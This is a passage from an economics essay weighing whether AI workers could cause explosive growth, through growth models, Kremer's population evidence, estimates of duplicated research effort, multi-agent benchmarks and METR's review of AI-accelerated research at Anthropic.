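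The ratio may also be higher for AI researchers than for people. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about 0.6 for human research after allowing for a decline in average ability as more people became researchers. Developers could avoid that decline by copying their most capable system. They could also use extra computing power for larger systems instead of more copies, which might reduce duplicated work. How much extra copies add depends on λ, which has to be estimated from data.

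Research has had much better returns in some fields than in the economy as a whole. Chip efficiency has grown five times as fast as the semiconductor research workforce, which implies a ratio of about 5. In the evidence that Trammell and Korinek review, the ratio for AI software is above 1. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that, in the simplest model of self-improving AI, these past growth rates determine whether the feedback loop explodes. But some of the progress in chips and software may have come from advances in other industries rather than from chip and software researchers, and a loop confined to software would still need computers and experiments.

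Other growth theories give more reason for caution. If research depends on experiments that have to happen one after another, the growth rate of technology could approach a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are. Bloom and colleagues' estimate can't rule this out, because a ratio of 0.32 is compatible with two large exponents or two tiny ones. Incentives could also limit research, because firms invest in an innovation expecting to profit before a rival overtakes them, and faster progress shortens that period.

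Either limit could keep automated research from causing explosive growth by itself. Neither would stop machines from copying themselves if production were also automated.

### Learning from production

Technology can improve through economic activity as well as research. Trammell and Korinek note that useful discoveries may depend on information from real economic activity, in which case even a vast number of virtual researchers would run short of that information unless the rest of the economy grew.

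In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, machines learn from the data that production generates, so more output leads to more data as well as more capital. The data also make machines better at tasks they already do. Once machines do nearly everything, doubling capital alone would double output, so doubling both capital and data more than doubles it.

Output in this model becomes infinite in finite time, even if extra data bring steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly. But this result requires that data never depreciate. That is a strong assumption, because products and methods would be changing ever faster, and records of how people did a job ten years earlier might be of little use.

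Full automation isn't guaranteed in the model either. With no capital accumulation and no sharing of data between tasks, the outcome depends on how easily one task can substitute for another and how quickly the returns to data diminish. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the economy has to keep performing the ones with little data, and machines learn them in the process. If substitution is easy, capital can concentrate on the tasks with plenty of data, and people may keep doing the rest indefinitely.

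Sharing data between tasks removes this obstacle. If a chain of related tasks connects every task to every other, data eventually spread far enough to automate them all. Weak links between tasks can still delay this for a long time, so that a small group of industries automates quickly while people do most of the work elsewhere.

### Feedback between AI research and the rest of the economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one research sector make research in others more productive. Better chips run more AI researchers, for instance, and better software gets more research out of each chip. Higher output also pays for more research and more computers, which creates a second feedback loop through the economy. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns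 to ideas.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the model, reports that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to cause explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. The 13% threshold is much lower than the aggregate condition suggests. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in final goods production.

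Under the aggregate condition, automating 13% of labor's tasks is not enough if labor's share of income is 60%. It raises capital's exponent from 0.40 to about 0.48, and adding 0.32 gives 0.80, well short of 1. The lower threshold comes from modeling AI hardware and software separately, since past hardware research has had far better returns than research in the economy as a whole.

It also depends on an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which leaves out the weak links that Jones and Tonetti emphasize. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important and reply that growth can still become explosive if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. That is true in their model, but it means a fixed 13% would no longer be enough.

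Crossing the threshold would not immediately bring rapid change. Just past it, output could still take many decades to reach the point where the equations give infinity. In one illustrative calculation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to that point within six years. The calculation leaves out bottlenecks, so it is better evidence of how strong the feedback could be than of how soon output would reach that point.

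### Objections to the models

Some economists think institutions, such as property rights and the rule of law, are a deeper cause of growth than the number of workers or ideas. If so, a larger workforce might achieve little without the right institutions. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this view should lower confidence in explosive growth, but they still find the basic mechanism persuasive, even if it explains history poorly. Their reply is strongest for countries whose institutions already support growth. It gives less reason to think those institutions could cope with output doubling every year or two, when courts, regulators and planning offices might become bottlenecks.

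The difficulty of finding ideas could also rise faster than it has in the past. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI research amplifies itself only while the feedback is stronger than the rate at which progress gets harder, so rising difficulty can end a period of acceleration. If the stock of useful technologies is finite, φ must eventually rise without limit. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that growth could still be explosive without any technological progress, if artificial workers were cheap enough. Harder research would weaken the case for accelerating growth much more than the case for fast growth.

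Natural resources could have a similar effect. If other inputs can't easily replace them, their share of income will rise as machines multiply, and β will fall. With λ/φ at 0.32, the condition for acceleration would fail once that share passed about 32%. The share is now below 5%, so Trammell and Korinek expect that automating both production and research in the near future would still bring a substantial period of accelerating growth.

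The most general objection is that all these models are applied far outside the conditions under which they have been tested. Modern economies have never had labor that could be accumulated like capital, and no country has sustained growth much above 10% a year. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have led to wrong predictions in the past. World growth was about 0.3% a year in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, and each rate was well outside the range of earlier experience.

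That reply shows that growth can leave its past range, but not that it will do so again. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth has risen about 30-fold since the agricultural era and that one new limit, the supply of people, appeared in that time. From that single case they derive a 40% chance that another limit would appear before growth rose another tenfold. They think the actual chance is substantially lower, partly because measured returns to scale are well above the 0.68 threshold. But those measurements also come from economies in which people do most of the work, so they can't show which input would become scarce once machines did it.

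## The historical record: population, ideas and the demographic transition

For most of history, economic output determined how many workers there were. Better crops and tools fed more people, who then came up with further improvements. This feedback, which Davidson expects AI to restore, could explain why the world's population grew faster as it grew larger.

### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, put the feedback into a short model. People work a fixed amount of land, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. With P for population and A for technology, output is

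Y = A × P^α

and income per person is A / P^(1 − α). The exponent 1 − α is land's share of output. Kremer calls one-third a generous estimate, because landlords who let land for a share of the crop usually took less than half.

The next assumption goes back to Thomas Malthus. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, summarize it as the view that better technology raised incomes only temporarily and eventually led to a larger population that was not much richer. In Kremer's version, population grows when income per person is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. This level need not be bare physical subsistence. It is the income at which births match deaths. If population adjusts immediately, income always equals ȳ, so

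P = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1 − α))

With land's share at one-third, doubling the level of technology allows eight times as many people to live at the same income. In terms of growth rates,

growth rate of P = growth rate of A / (1 − α)

Kremer also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Since everyone can use an invention, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people:

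growth rate of A = g × P

Here g is research productivity per person. Substituting this into the previous equation gives

growth rate of P = (g / (1 − α)) × P

A population twice as large therefore has twice the growth rate, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. If technology had instead improved at a constant rate, population would have grown exponentially, at a rate that did not depend on its size.

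Population's growth rate is exactly proportional to its size only if ideas don't get harder to find. With the more general idea production function, this rate is proportional to P^(λ − (1 − α)φ), so growth speeds up only if λ/φ is greater than land's share of output. This is the same condition as for self-reproducing machines, with people as the accumulable input. Kremer's estimates imply a ratio of 2, because he assumes that technology in modern economies grows by 2% a year and population by 1%. Bloom and colleagues' ratio of 0.32 compares technology with research effort, which has grown much faster than population.

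At 0.32, the condition narrowly fails if land's share is one-third. It holds easily if the share is one-tenth, a value Kremer uses to illustrate a version of his model with capital. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, also found that the model may no longer predict accelerating growth when its parameters come from more recent data.

### Population growth over a million years

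Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from 1,000,000 BC to 1990, most of which come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. For each of 37 periods, Kremer compared the population at the start with its average growth rate until the next estimate. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year, and the fitted line passes almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires.

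| Start of period | World population | Growth per year | Growth at 0.52% per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 million | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

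Population size accounts for 92% of the variation in growth, but most of that variation comes from the last two centuries. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the figure fell to 62%, though the slope barely changed. Three other sets of historical estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

Kremer also considered whether technology might have accelerated by itself, with each idea leading to more ideas regardless of population. To match the historical pattern, technology's growth rate would have had to rise about eightfold each time technology doubled. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such rise in its growth rate.

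### How much of the early record is guesswork

Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, shows that the atlas's figures for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones wrote that they had nothing to base calculations on for the Maghreb before the 19th century, yet they gave population totals for it. They assigned the same growth between AD 1 and 1000 to 35% of countries, and they often inferred a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

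The errors are large enough to change the result. By Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600, so the growth rate roughly doubled well before the Industrial Revolution. Those rates use the atlas's estimate of 170 million people in AD 1. Another source in Kremer's appendix gives a range with a midpoint of 300 million. If 300 million is right, the rates become 0.043% and 0.037%, which means growth slowed slightly.

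Kremer anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that random errors should hide the relationship between population size and growth, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast. He also argued that authors who expected exponential growth would have smoothed away any acceleration. But Guinnane points out that the atlas's errors are not random, because its figures are rounded. McEvedy and Jones also defended their low figure for AD 1 partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected, so their smoothing may have removed a slowdown.

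Even if the figures are accurate, the pre-industrial ones don't clearly favor Kremer's model. Garfinkel fitted a curve to the data up to 1700 in which the growth rate depends on population raised to some power. Kremer's simple model implies a power of 1, and exponential growth implies a power of 0. The estimate was between about −0.2 and 0.5. A commenter on Garfinkel's post noted that any power above zero would still mean accelerating growth, but the range includes zero.

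Archaeologists can also estimate past populations roughly by counting the radiocarbon-dated finds from each period, since more people leave more remains. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2024) used this method in eight parts of the world, including the Middle East, China, the Andes and Australia, and found the same positive relationship between population size and growth that appeared during the Industrial Revolution.

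This supports the feedback on a regional scale, but not a single acceleration lasting thousands of years. Each region had five to ten waves of growth, which sped up and then slowed down. Lima and colleagues also chose periods of expansion before fitting their model, which made a positive relationship easier to find.

Results from other archaeological work are less consistent. Summarizing earlier findings, *A model of long-term population growth* describes roughly exponential growth on nearly every continent, among foragers as well as farmers, interrupted by recessions and long periods with little change. In northern South America, *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026) estimates growth of only 0.8% per century for more than 9,000 years, followed by 11% per century from about 3,600 years ago. The statistical model assumed two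 periods of exponential growth with a break between them, so it could not have detected a gradual acceleration.

### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's second test depends much less on exact population figures. It has to compare regions that had no contact with one another, because modern countries share ideas. Belgium, for example, had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology from everywhere.

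The end of the last ice age created such regions. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If the regions began with similar technology and about the same number of people per square kilometer, the largest ones had the most potential inventors. Kremer's model predicts that they would also have the most advanced technology when contact resumed around 1500.

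Technology levels followed the predicted order, with the Old World the most advanced. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Mainland Australia's people were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even Australian technologies such as the boomerang, the spear-thrower and fire-making. Tasmanians had also lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

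Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island lowers it to 1 in 120. Kremer also chose a value for research productivity that made his model match the Old World, then calculated the population density the model predicted for each region in 1500.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model |
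|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model is about right for Australia and Tasmania but predicts less than a sixth of the estimated population of the Americas. It also requires research productivity about six times higher than the first test implies. Kremer attributes part of the mismatch to poor starting figures and to treating sub-Saharan Africa as part of a connected Old World.

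The ranking would hold even if the population estimates were far off, which makes this the better of the two tests. Its main weaknesses are that it has only four or five cases and that land area affects more than population. A continent has more kinds of plants, animals and minerals than an island, which could also have helped its people develop technology. The test can't separate the two explanations, although Tasmania's loss of technology is easier to explain by a shortage of people than by a shortage of materials its people had once used.

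### A long trend or a single break

Garfinkel thinks the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-time change rather than the latest stage of a long acceleration. Earlier farming societies depended on plants and muscle for energy, most people had no education, and organized research barely existed. Much of their growth came from clearing land and spreading existing crops, which the model counts as invention. Garfinkel also cites Robert Allen's explanation for why industrialization began in England, which has little to do with population size. Trade had raised wages there and coal was cheap, so labor-saving machines were worth developing.

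Institutions could have been another cause. Growth varies widely among modern countries in ways that population does not explain, and it has surged in some places after a barrier such as a bad political system was removed. Kremer accepts that institutions may explain most differences between countries and over short periods. He argues that their effects average out over very long periods if they are unrelated to population. But one lasting improvement in institutions around 1800 would not average out, and a test that included only population would attribute the effect of that improvement to population.

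A commenter who replied to Garfinkel agreed that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to use, but still preferred the long trend. After 1500 the data improve, and growth rose over several centuries instead of jumping. Explaining growth by separate revolutions also requires more assumptions, including some reason why many changes happened together. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also boosted the Old World's population around then, which makes the underlying trend harder to see.

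Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems fair. If the growth rate broke from its earlier trend only once, history offers much less support for the idea that growth accelerates because the number of workers grows.

### Richer families and fewer children

By 1960 the trend looked strong enough for Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues to extrapolate it, presumably as a joke, to an infinite world population on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population reached eight billion in November 2022. At that size, Kremer's slope would imply growth of about 4.2% a year, but Gilson (2022) reported in *Baby Bust* the next month that the population was growing more slowly than at any time in over 70 years.

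Kremer's fuller model explains why the acceleration ended. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so income gradually rises above ȳ as progress speeds up. Extra income raises population growth among poor families, partly because fewer people die, but lowers it among richer ones. When wages are higher, parents give up more income to spend time raising children, and they may choose to have fewer children and educate each for longer.

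Population growth therefore has a maximum. Once technology improves too fast for population to keep up, income per person rises faster, and birth rates eventually fall. This demographic transition ends the feedback because extra output no longer leads to more people, although people still produce ideas.

The break that Davidson dates to about 1880 applies to the richest countries. World population growth kept rising until the 1960s. It has slowed since then but is still above zero, although birth rates in many countries are now too low to keep their populations stable without immigration. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. In United Nations data from 2019, the average was 1.7 in high-income countries and in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. In the United States, the average fell from about 3.6 in 1960 to 1.62 in 2023, according to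 *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*.

### Growth from more researchers

In Charles Jones's semi-endogenous growth models, living standards kept rising after the feedback between population and ideas ended because the number of researchers kept growing. In the long run, the number of researchers can keep growing only if the population of the countries that produce ideas also grows.

US research effort has grown much faster than the population. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) estimates that research effort grew by 4.2% a year, while the part of productivity that comes from ideas grew by 1.61%, a ratio of 0.38. At that ratio, population growth of 1% a year would sustain productivity growth of only 0.38%. Research effort could outgrow the population because a rising share of workers did research, but that share can't rise forever.

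*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) concludes that rising research intensity, better education and better use of workers' talents have kept US growth above its long-run rate for more than 50 years. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights that these temporary sources account for 1.7 of the roughly 2 percentage points of yearly growth since the 1950s. Jones names AI that assists or replaces researchers as one thing that could prevent a slowdown. India and China may also have many talented people who never had the chance to do research.

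The outlook is worse if the population shrinks. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, shows that living standards would then stop rising because the total amount of future research would be finite. If everyone contributed to research and the population fell by 1% a year, all future research would equal 100 more years at today's level.

If technology and income are now growing by 1% a year and ideas don't get harder to find, those 100 years are worth a factor of e, so income eventually reaches 2.7 times its present level. If ideas get harder to find as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimate, φ is about 3 when λ is 1. In that case the final level of technology is

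A* = A₀ × (1 + 3 × 0.01 / 0.01)^(1/3) = 1.59 × A₀

Income would end up about 60% higher than today. With λ at three-quarters and φ at 2, values that also fit the data, it would end up roughly 90% higher. Technology would take between 85 and 133 years to get halfway to its final level. A constant population would avoid this ceiling because it would keep adding ideas, so living standards would keep rising, though ever more slowly.

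Better education can't easily replace the missing people. Each generation has to start learning from scratch, so 16 years of school would have to produce ever more skill to keep making up for falling numbers. Policy could raise birth rates, but Jones finds that even an ideal government could get stuck with a shrinking population if it waited too long, because extra people would by then add few ideas relative to the existing stock of ideas. AI seems unlikely to restore the old feedback through human births, since it raises fertility only modestly in the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*.

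### AI workers in place of births

AI workers could restore the missing link from output to workers. In Kremer's model, income per person always equals ȳ, so the number of people is

N = Y / ȳ

Erdil and Besiroglu model the number of AI workers as the result of investment:

change in N = s × f × Y / c − δN

Here s is the gross reinvestment rate, f is the share of investment spent on AI workers, c is the cost of one AI worker and δ is depreciation. If output doubled and stayed at that level, the human population in Kremer's model would double. The number of AI workers would also eventually double if s, f, c and δ stayed the same. In both cases, more workers produce more goods and, if some of their effort goes into research, more ideas.

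The parallel ends there, because people multiply through births, which limits the speed of the human feedback. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that sustained economic growth has not been much faster than the highest rates of population growth, around 3%. AI workers don't have to grow up, so we can infer little from history's slow pace about how fast they could multiply. Their number would depend on how much owners invested and what each worker cost.

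Investment is also a choice, whereas population in a subsistence economy rises whenever income exceeds ȳ, without anyone planning a larger workforce. An investor builds another AI worker only if it is likely to earn more than it costs. Owners could consume more of their income as they got richer, or governments could restrict construction. The demographic transition is not a reason to expect either outcome, since it happened partly because raising children takes up parents' time, and manufacturing AI workers would not.

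AI workers need not be held at subsistence either. In Kremer's model, every improvement in technology eventually supports more people at the same income. An AI worker could produce far more than it needs for electricity and repairs, and its owner could invest or consume the surplus. Competition between AI workers might push their earnings down toward the cost of building and running them, but better technology could also lower that cost. The same output would then support more workers, whereas in Kremer's model the subsistence income ȳ never falls.

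The weak population data therefore matter less for this part of the argument, because we know without them that investment can produce more machines. The historical evidence is more relevant to whether more workers speed up discovery, but human and AI workers differ here too. Kremer assumes that anyone might invent something while doing ordinary work, whereas AI workers would add to research only if their owners assigned them to it or if their ordinary work also generated useful knowledge.

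## Tests of what extra copies of an AI worker add

A firm with one good AI worker could run a thousand copies of it, but the thousandth copy might add much less than the first. The copies might run short of other inputs, such as machines or laboratory space, or repeat one another's work and mistakes. Investment can relieve a shortage of machines, but the amount of repetition depends on how different the copies are and how they divide the work.

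### Ten times the workers with the same machines

Suppose that labor earns 65% of income and that the number of workers rises tenfold overnight, while everything they work with stays the same. With a Cobb-Douglas production function, output rises by a factor of 10^0.65, or about 4.5. That assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, and most estimates are lower. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is

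Y = 1 / (0.35/K + 0.65/L)

where K stands for all inputs other than labor, and K and L both start at 1. Raising L to 10 gives 1/(0.35 + 0.065), or 2.4. An infinite workforce would remove only the second term, leaving a ceiling of 1/0.35, or about 2.9.

| Workers | Other inputs | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Unchanged | 4.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 times | Unchanged | 89 times | 2.9 times |
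| 10 times | 2 times | 5.7 times | 4.2 times |
| 10 times | 5 times | 7.8 times | 7.4 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

At the lower elasticity, an extra worker now adds only about 6% as much as before the tenfold increase. An extra machine adds nearly six times as much, because ten workers now share each machine that one worker used before. Owners therefore have a strong reason to build more. If the capital-output ratio starts at 3, gross reinvestment is 20% of output and depreciation is 5%, capital was growing by 1.7% a year before the new workers arrived. Afterwards it grows by 11% a year and doubles in about seven years. By then output is 4.2 times its original level, up from 2.4 times just after the workers arrived. This calculation assumes owners can build everything except labor, but they can't build land.

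In Restrepo's model, the shortage disappears once computers do all the bottleneck work, because owners can then spread new computing power across every kind of work instead of concentrating it in one.

### Discovering the same thing twice

When two researchers make the same discovery, their work yields only one discovery. Ordinary production has little of this problem, because a robot that bakes a second identical loaf still adds to output. Economists therefore measure duplication mainly in research, where the duplication exponent, λ, relates the rate of discovery to research effort.

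| λ | Discovery with 10 times the researchers | Discovery with 1,000 times | What the 1,000th researcher adds, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 100% |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 178 times | 13% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 4 times | 0.08% |

From past growth rates, economists can estimate only the ratio of λ to φ, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find. To estimate λ separately, they need cases where research effort varies while existing knowledge is the same, such as firms or countries that can draw on the same science. They then estimate how much research output rises with each 1% increase in effort.

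Published estimates vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates in which the exponent closest to λ ranges from 0.10 to 0.85. A thousandfold increase in researchers would double the rate of discovery at the bottom of that range and multiply it by 355 at the top. Sequeira and Neves pooled published results in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (2020) because the results differed so much. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes their finding as fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs.

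λ is hard to estimate partly because research effort and output are hard to measure. Studies count effort in dollars or full-time researchers, and output in patents or total factor productivity. But a patent can cover a major invention or a trivial one, and productivity also changes for reasons unrelated to research. Cause and effect are hard to separate too, since firms with promising ideas hire more researchers, which makes λ look larger than it is. A fixed supply of laboratories makes λ look smaller than it is, because when researchers multiply but their equipment doesn't, the effects of the equipment shortage are mistaken for duplicated work.

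All these figures describe people. AI researchers copied from one system might duplicate more of each other's work than people do, because they would tend to have the same ideas, or less if each could check everything the others had already tried. If λ were half as large for AI as for people and φ were the same, λ/φ would halve, which would make accelerating growth harder to reach.

The form of the equation matters as much as the exponent. With λ at three-quarters, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that a decade of rapid growth in AI research effort would raise the level of technology about 50-fold, equivalent to over 300 years of progress at the usual pace. It also considers a version in which the growth rate of technology depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers and ideas do not get harder to find. In that version, going from 10 million researchers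 to 10 billion would speed up growth by only 43%.

### Many attempts at one task

The simplest use of extra copies is to give them all the same task and keep the best result. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed 65% of the time, and at least one of a hundred almost always will. But an average of 10% could also mean that the system always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, in which case a hundred copies do no better than one. Real systems probably fall between these two cases, so extra attempts would help until the only tasks left are ones that no copy can do.

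Someone also has to recognize the best result. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined AI-written fixes for real software problems. All had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half. If tests are the only check, a firm that runs a hundred copies may pick a fix that passes but isn't good enough to use.

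When no test exists, copies can vote on the answer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites a score of 89% by five agents on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The paper notes that results on one-step problems like these improve steadily as the team grows, because voting cancels out individual errors.

That works only if the errors differ. Suppose that each copy answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time. A majority of 101 independent copies would be right about 98% of the time, but 101 copies that always erred together would still be right only 60% of the time. More generally, if the errors in n estimates have a correlation of r with one another, their average is as reliable as that of

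n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With r at 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent ones, a thousand are worth five, and no number is worth more than five.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Counting only these questions avoids rating two good models as similar just because both get most questions right. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between models that were individually more accurate, which weakens the case for relying on better models to check one another's work.

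Some of this agreement may be harmless, because the measure treats all wrong answers alike, and two accurate models may both choose the wrong answer closest to the truth. But the comparison is between different models, and copies of a single model probably share even more errors.

### Teams of agents

Copies can also divide a task. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a final step only joined their results. The others had a coordinator, discussion among all the agents, or both. Single agents and teams got the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps.

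| Task | Worst team compared with one agent | Best team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis divides easily because different agents can search different sources at once. Using a team with a coordinator raised the average success rate from 35% to 63%. The steps in the planning tasks mostly had to happen in order. To make a stone wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team had separate agents check the recipe and the inventory, even though the crafting agent could have checked both instantly. The team used much of its budget on messages.

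Teams also tended to do worse once a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks, because the burden of coordination then outweighed the improvement still possible. Overall, teams failed 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The study also reports that errors were amplified 17.2-fold in teams without coordination and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator, but these figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on records of the agents' activity.

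These results show when splitting a fixed budget among several agents is a mistake. They don't show what happens when the budget grows, as it would in an economy that builds more AI workers and adds the computing power to run them. A sensible firm also wouldn't put a whole team on a three-step job. Ten agents working on ten separate planning tasks should complete about ten times as many as one agent. The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. If the 45% pattern holds, newer models have less need for teams on the same tasks, although people will also give them harder ones.

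Larger teams have more communication to manage. If every agent talks to every other, eight agents form 28 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of different sizes on building web applications and measured their use of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In the one workflow tested, tokens used per agent fell until a team had about eight members and then rose, while the total kept growing. Larger teams could still be useful, since token use doesn't measure how good the finished applications were.

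A benchmark can't show how much a thousand extra AI workers would add to an economy, because its list of tasks is fixed. Firms with more workers can start new projects, buy equipment and reorganize, all of which would raise the value of extra copies. But a benchmark can overstate their value because it scores every correct answer equally, while customers will pay less for each additional unit of the same service. It also leaves out the materials, machines and permits that real projects need.

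### What copies can share

Every human worker needs years of care and schooling, but a developer trains an AI system once, and each copy starts with everything the original learned. If training costs $1 billion, the training cost per copy is $1 million for a thousand copies and $1,000 for a million copies, not counting the cost of running them.

A developer can also train several candidates and copy only the best. Among a thousand people whose ability follows a normal distribution, the most able is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and an employer can hire that person only once. Copies of an AI worker with that ability could fill all thousand jobs. When one copy finds a better method, the developer can pass it on to the rest, though a mistake can spread the same way.

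Selection and shared learning make the copies more alike, so they also increase the risk of repeated work and shared errors. Developers can specialize copies by giving them different tools, instructions or further training, which costs more but makes them less likely to all try the same thing. The best arrangement is probably many specialists, each copied as often as its kind of work requires.

Extra computing power can sometimes make an AI worker faster instead of adding more copies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold speedup to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten colleagues would add less than the speedup because they would have to coordinate. A faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work, but still has to wait for experiments to finish.

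### AI research at Anthropic

AI companies use AI workers in research more than most employers do, so they offer some of the best field evidence. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, let METR spend 11 weeks examining its internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

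The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached that figure.

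Doubling the pace of progress seems to have taken far more than twice the labor. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, estimates the increase in labor from the doubling in pace. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, the labor needed rises with the square of the speedup, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Easy improvements also run out sooner, so Cotra thinks it may now take about ten times as much.

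Getting twice the progress from ten times the labor implies an exponent of about 0.3. Cotra's calculation attributes the shortfall in progress to limited computing power and harder problems and leaves out duplicated work, so this exponent is not an estimate of λ. The tenfold figure comes from an assumed formula, and Cotra's only separate support for it is informal reports by Anthropic staff that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

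People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers said that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people felt more productive than they were. METR also found signs that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers would have given Anthropic a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to

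labor^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45

Doubling progress by adding only labor takes about 3.5 times as much labor, but if computing power grows at the same rate as labor, doubling both is enough. Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli is referring to the computing power used to test ideas.

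If he is right, AI labor achieved less on its own than METR's estimate suggests. But his account is fairly encouraging for economic growth, because it describes a company relieving a shortage by buying more of the scarce input. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so this finding is also hard to check.

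### Untested ideas in other sciences

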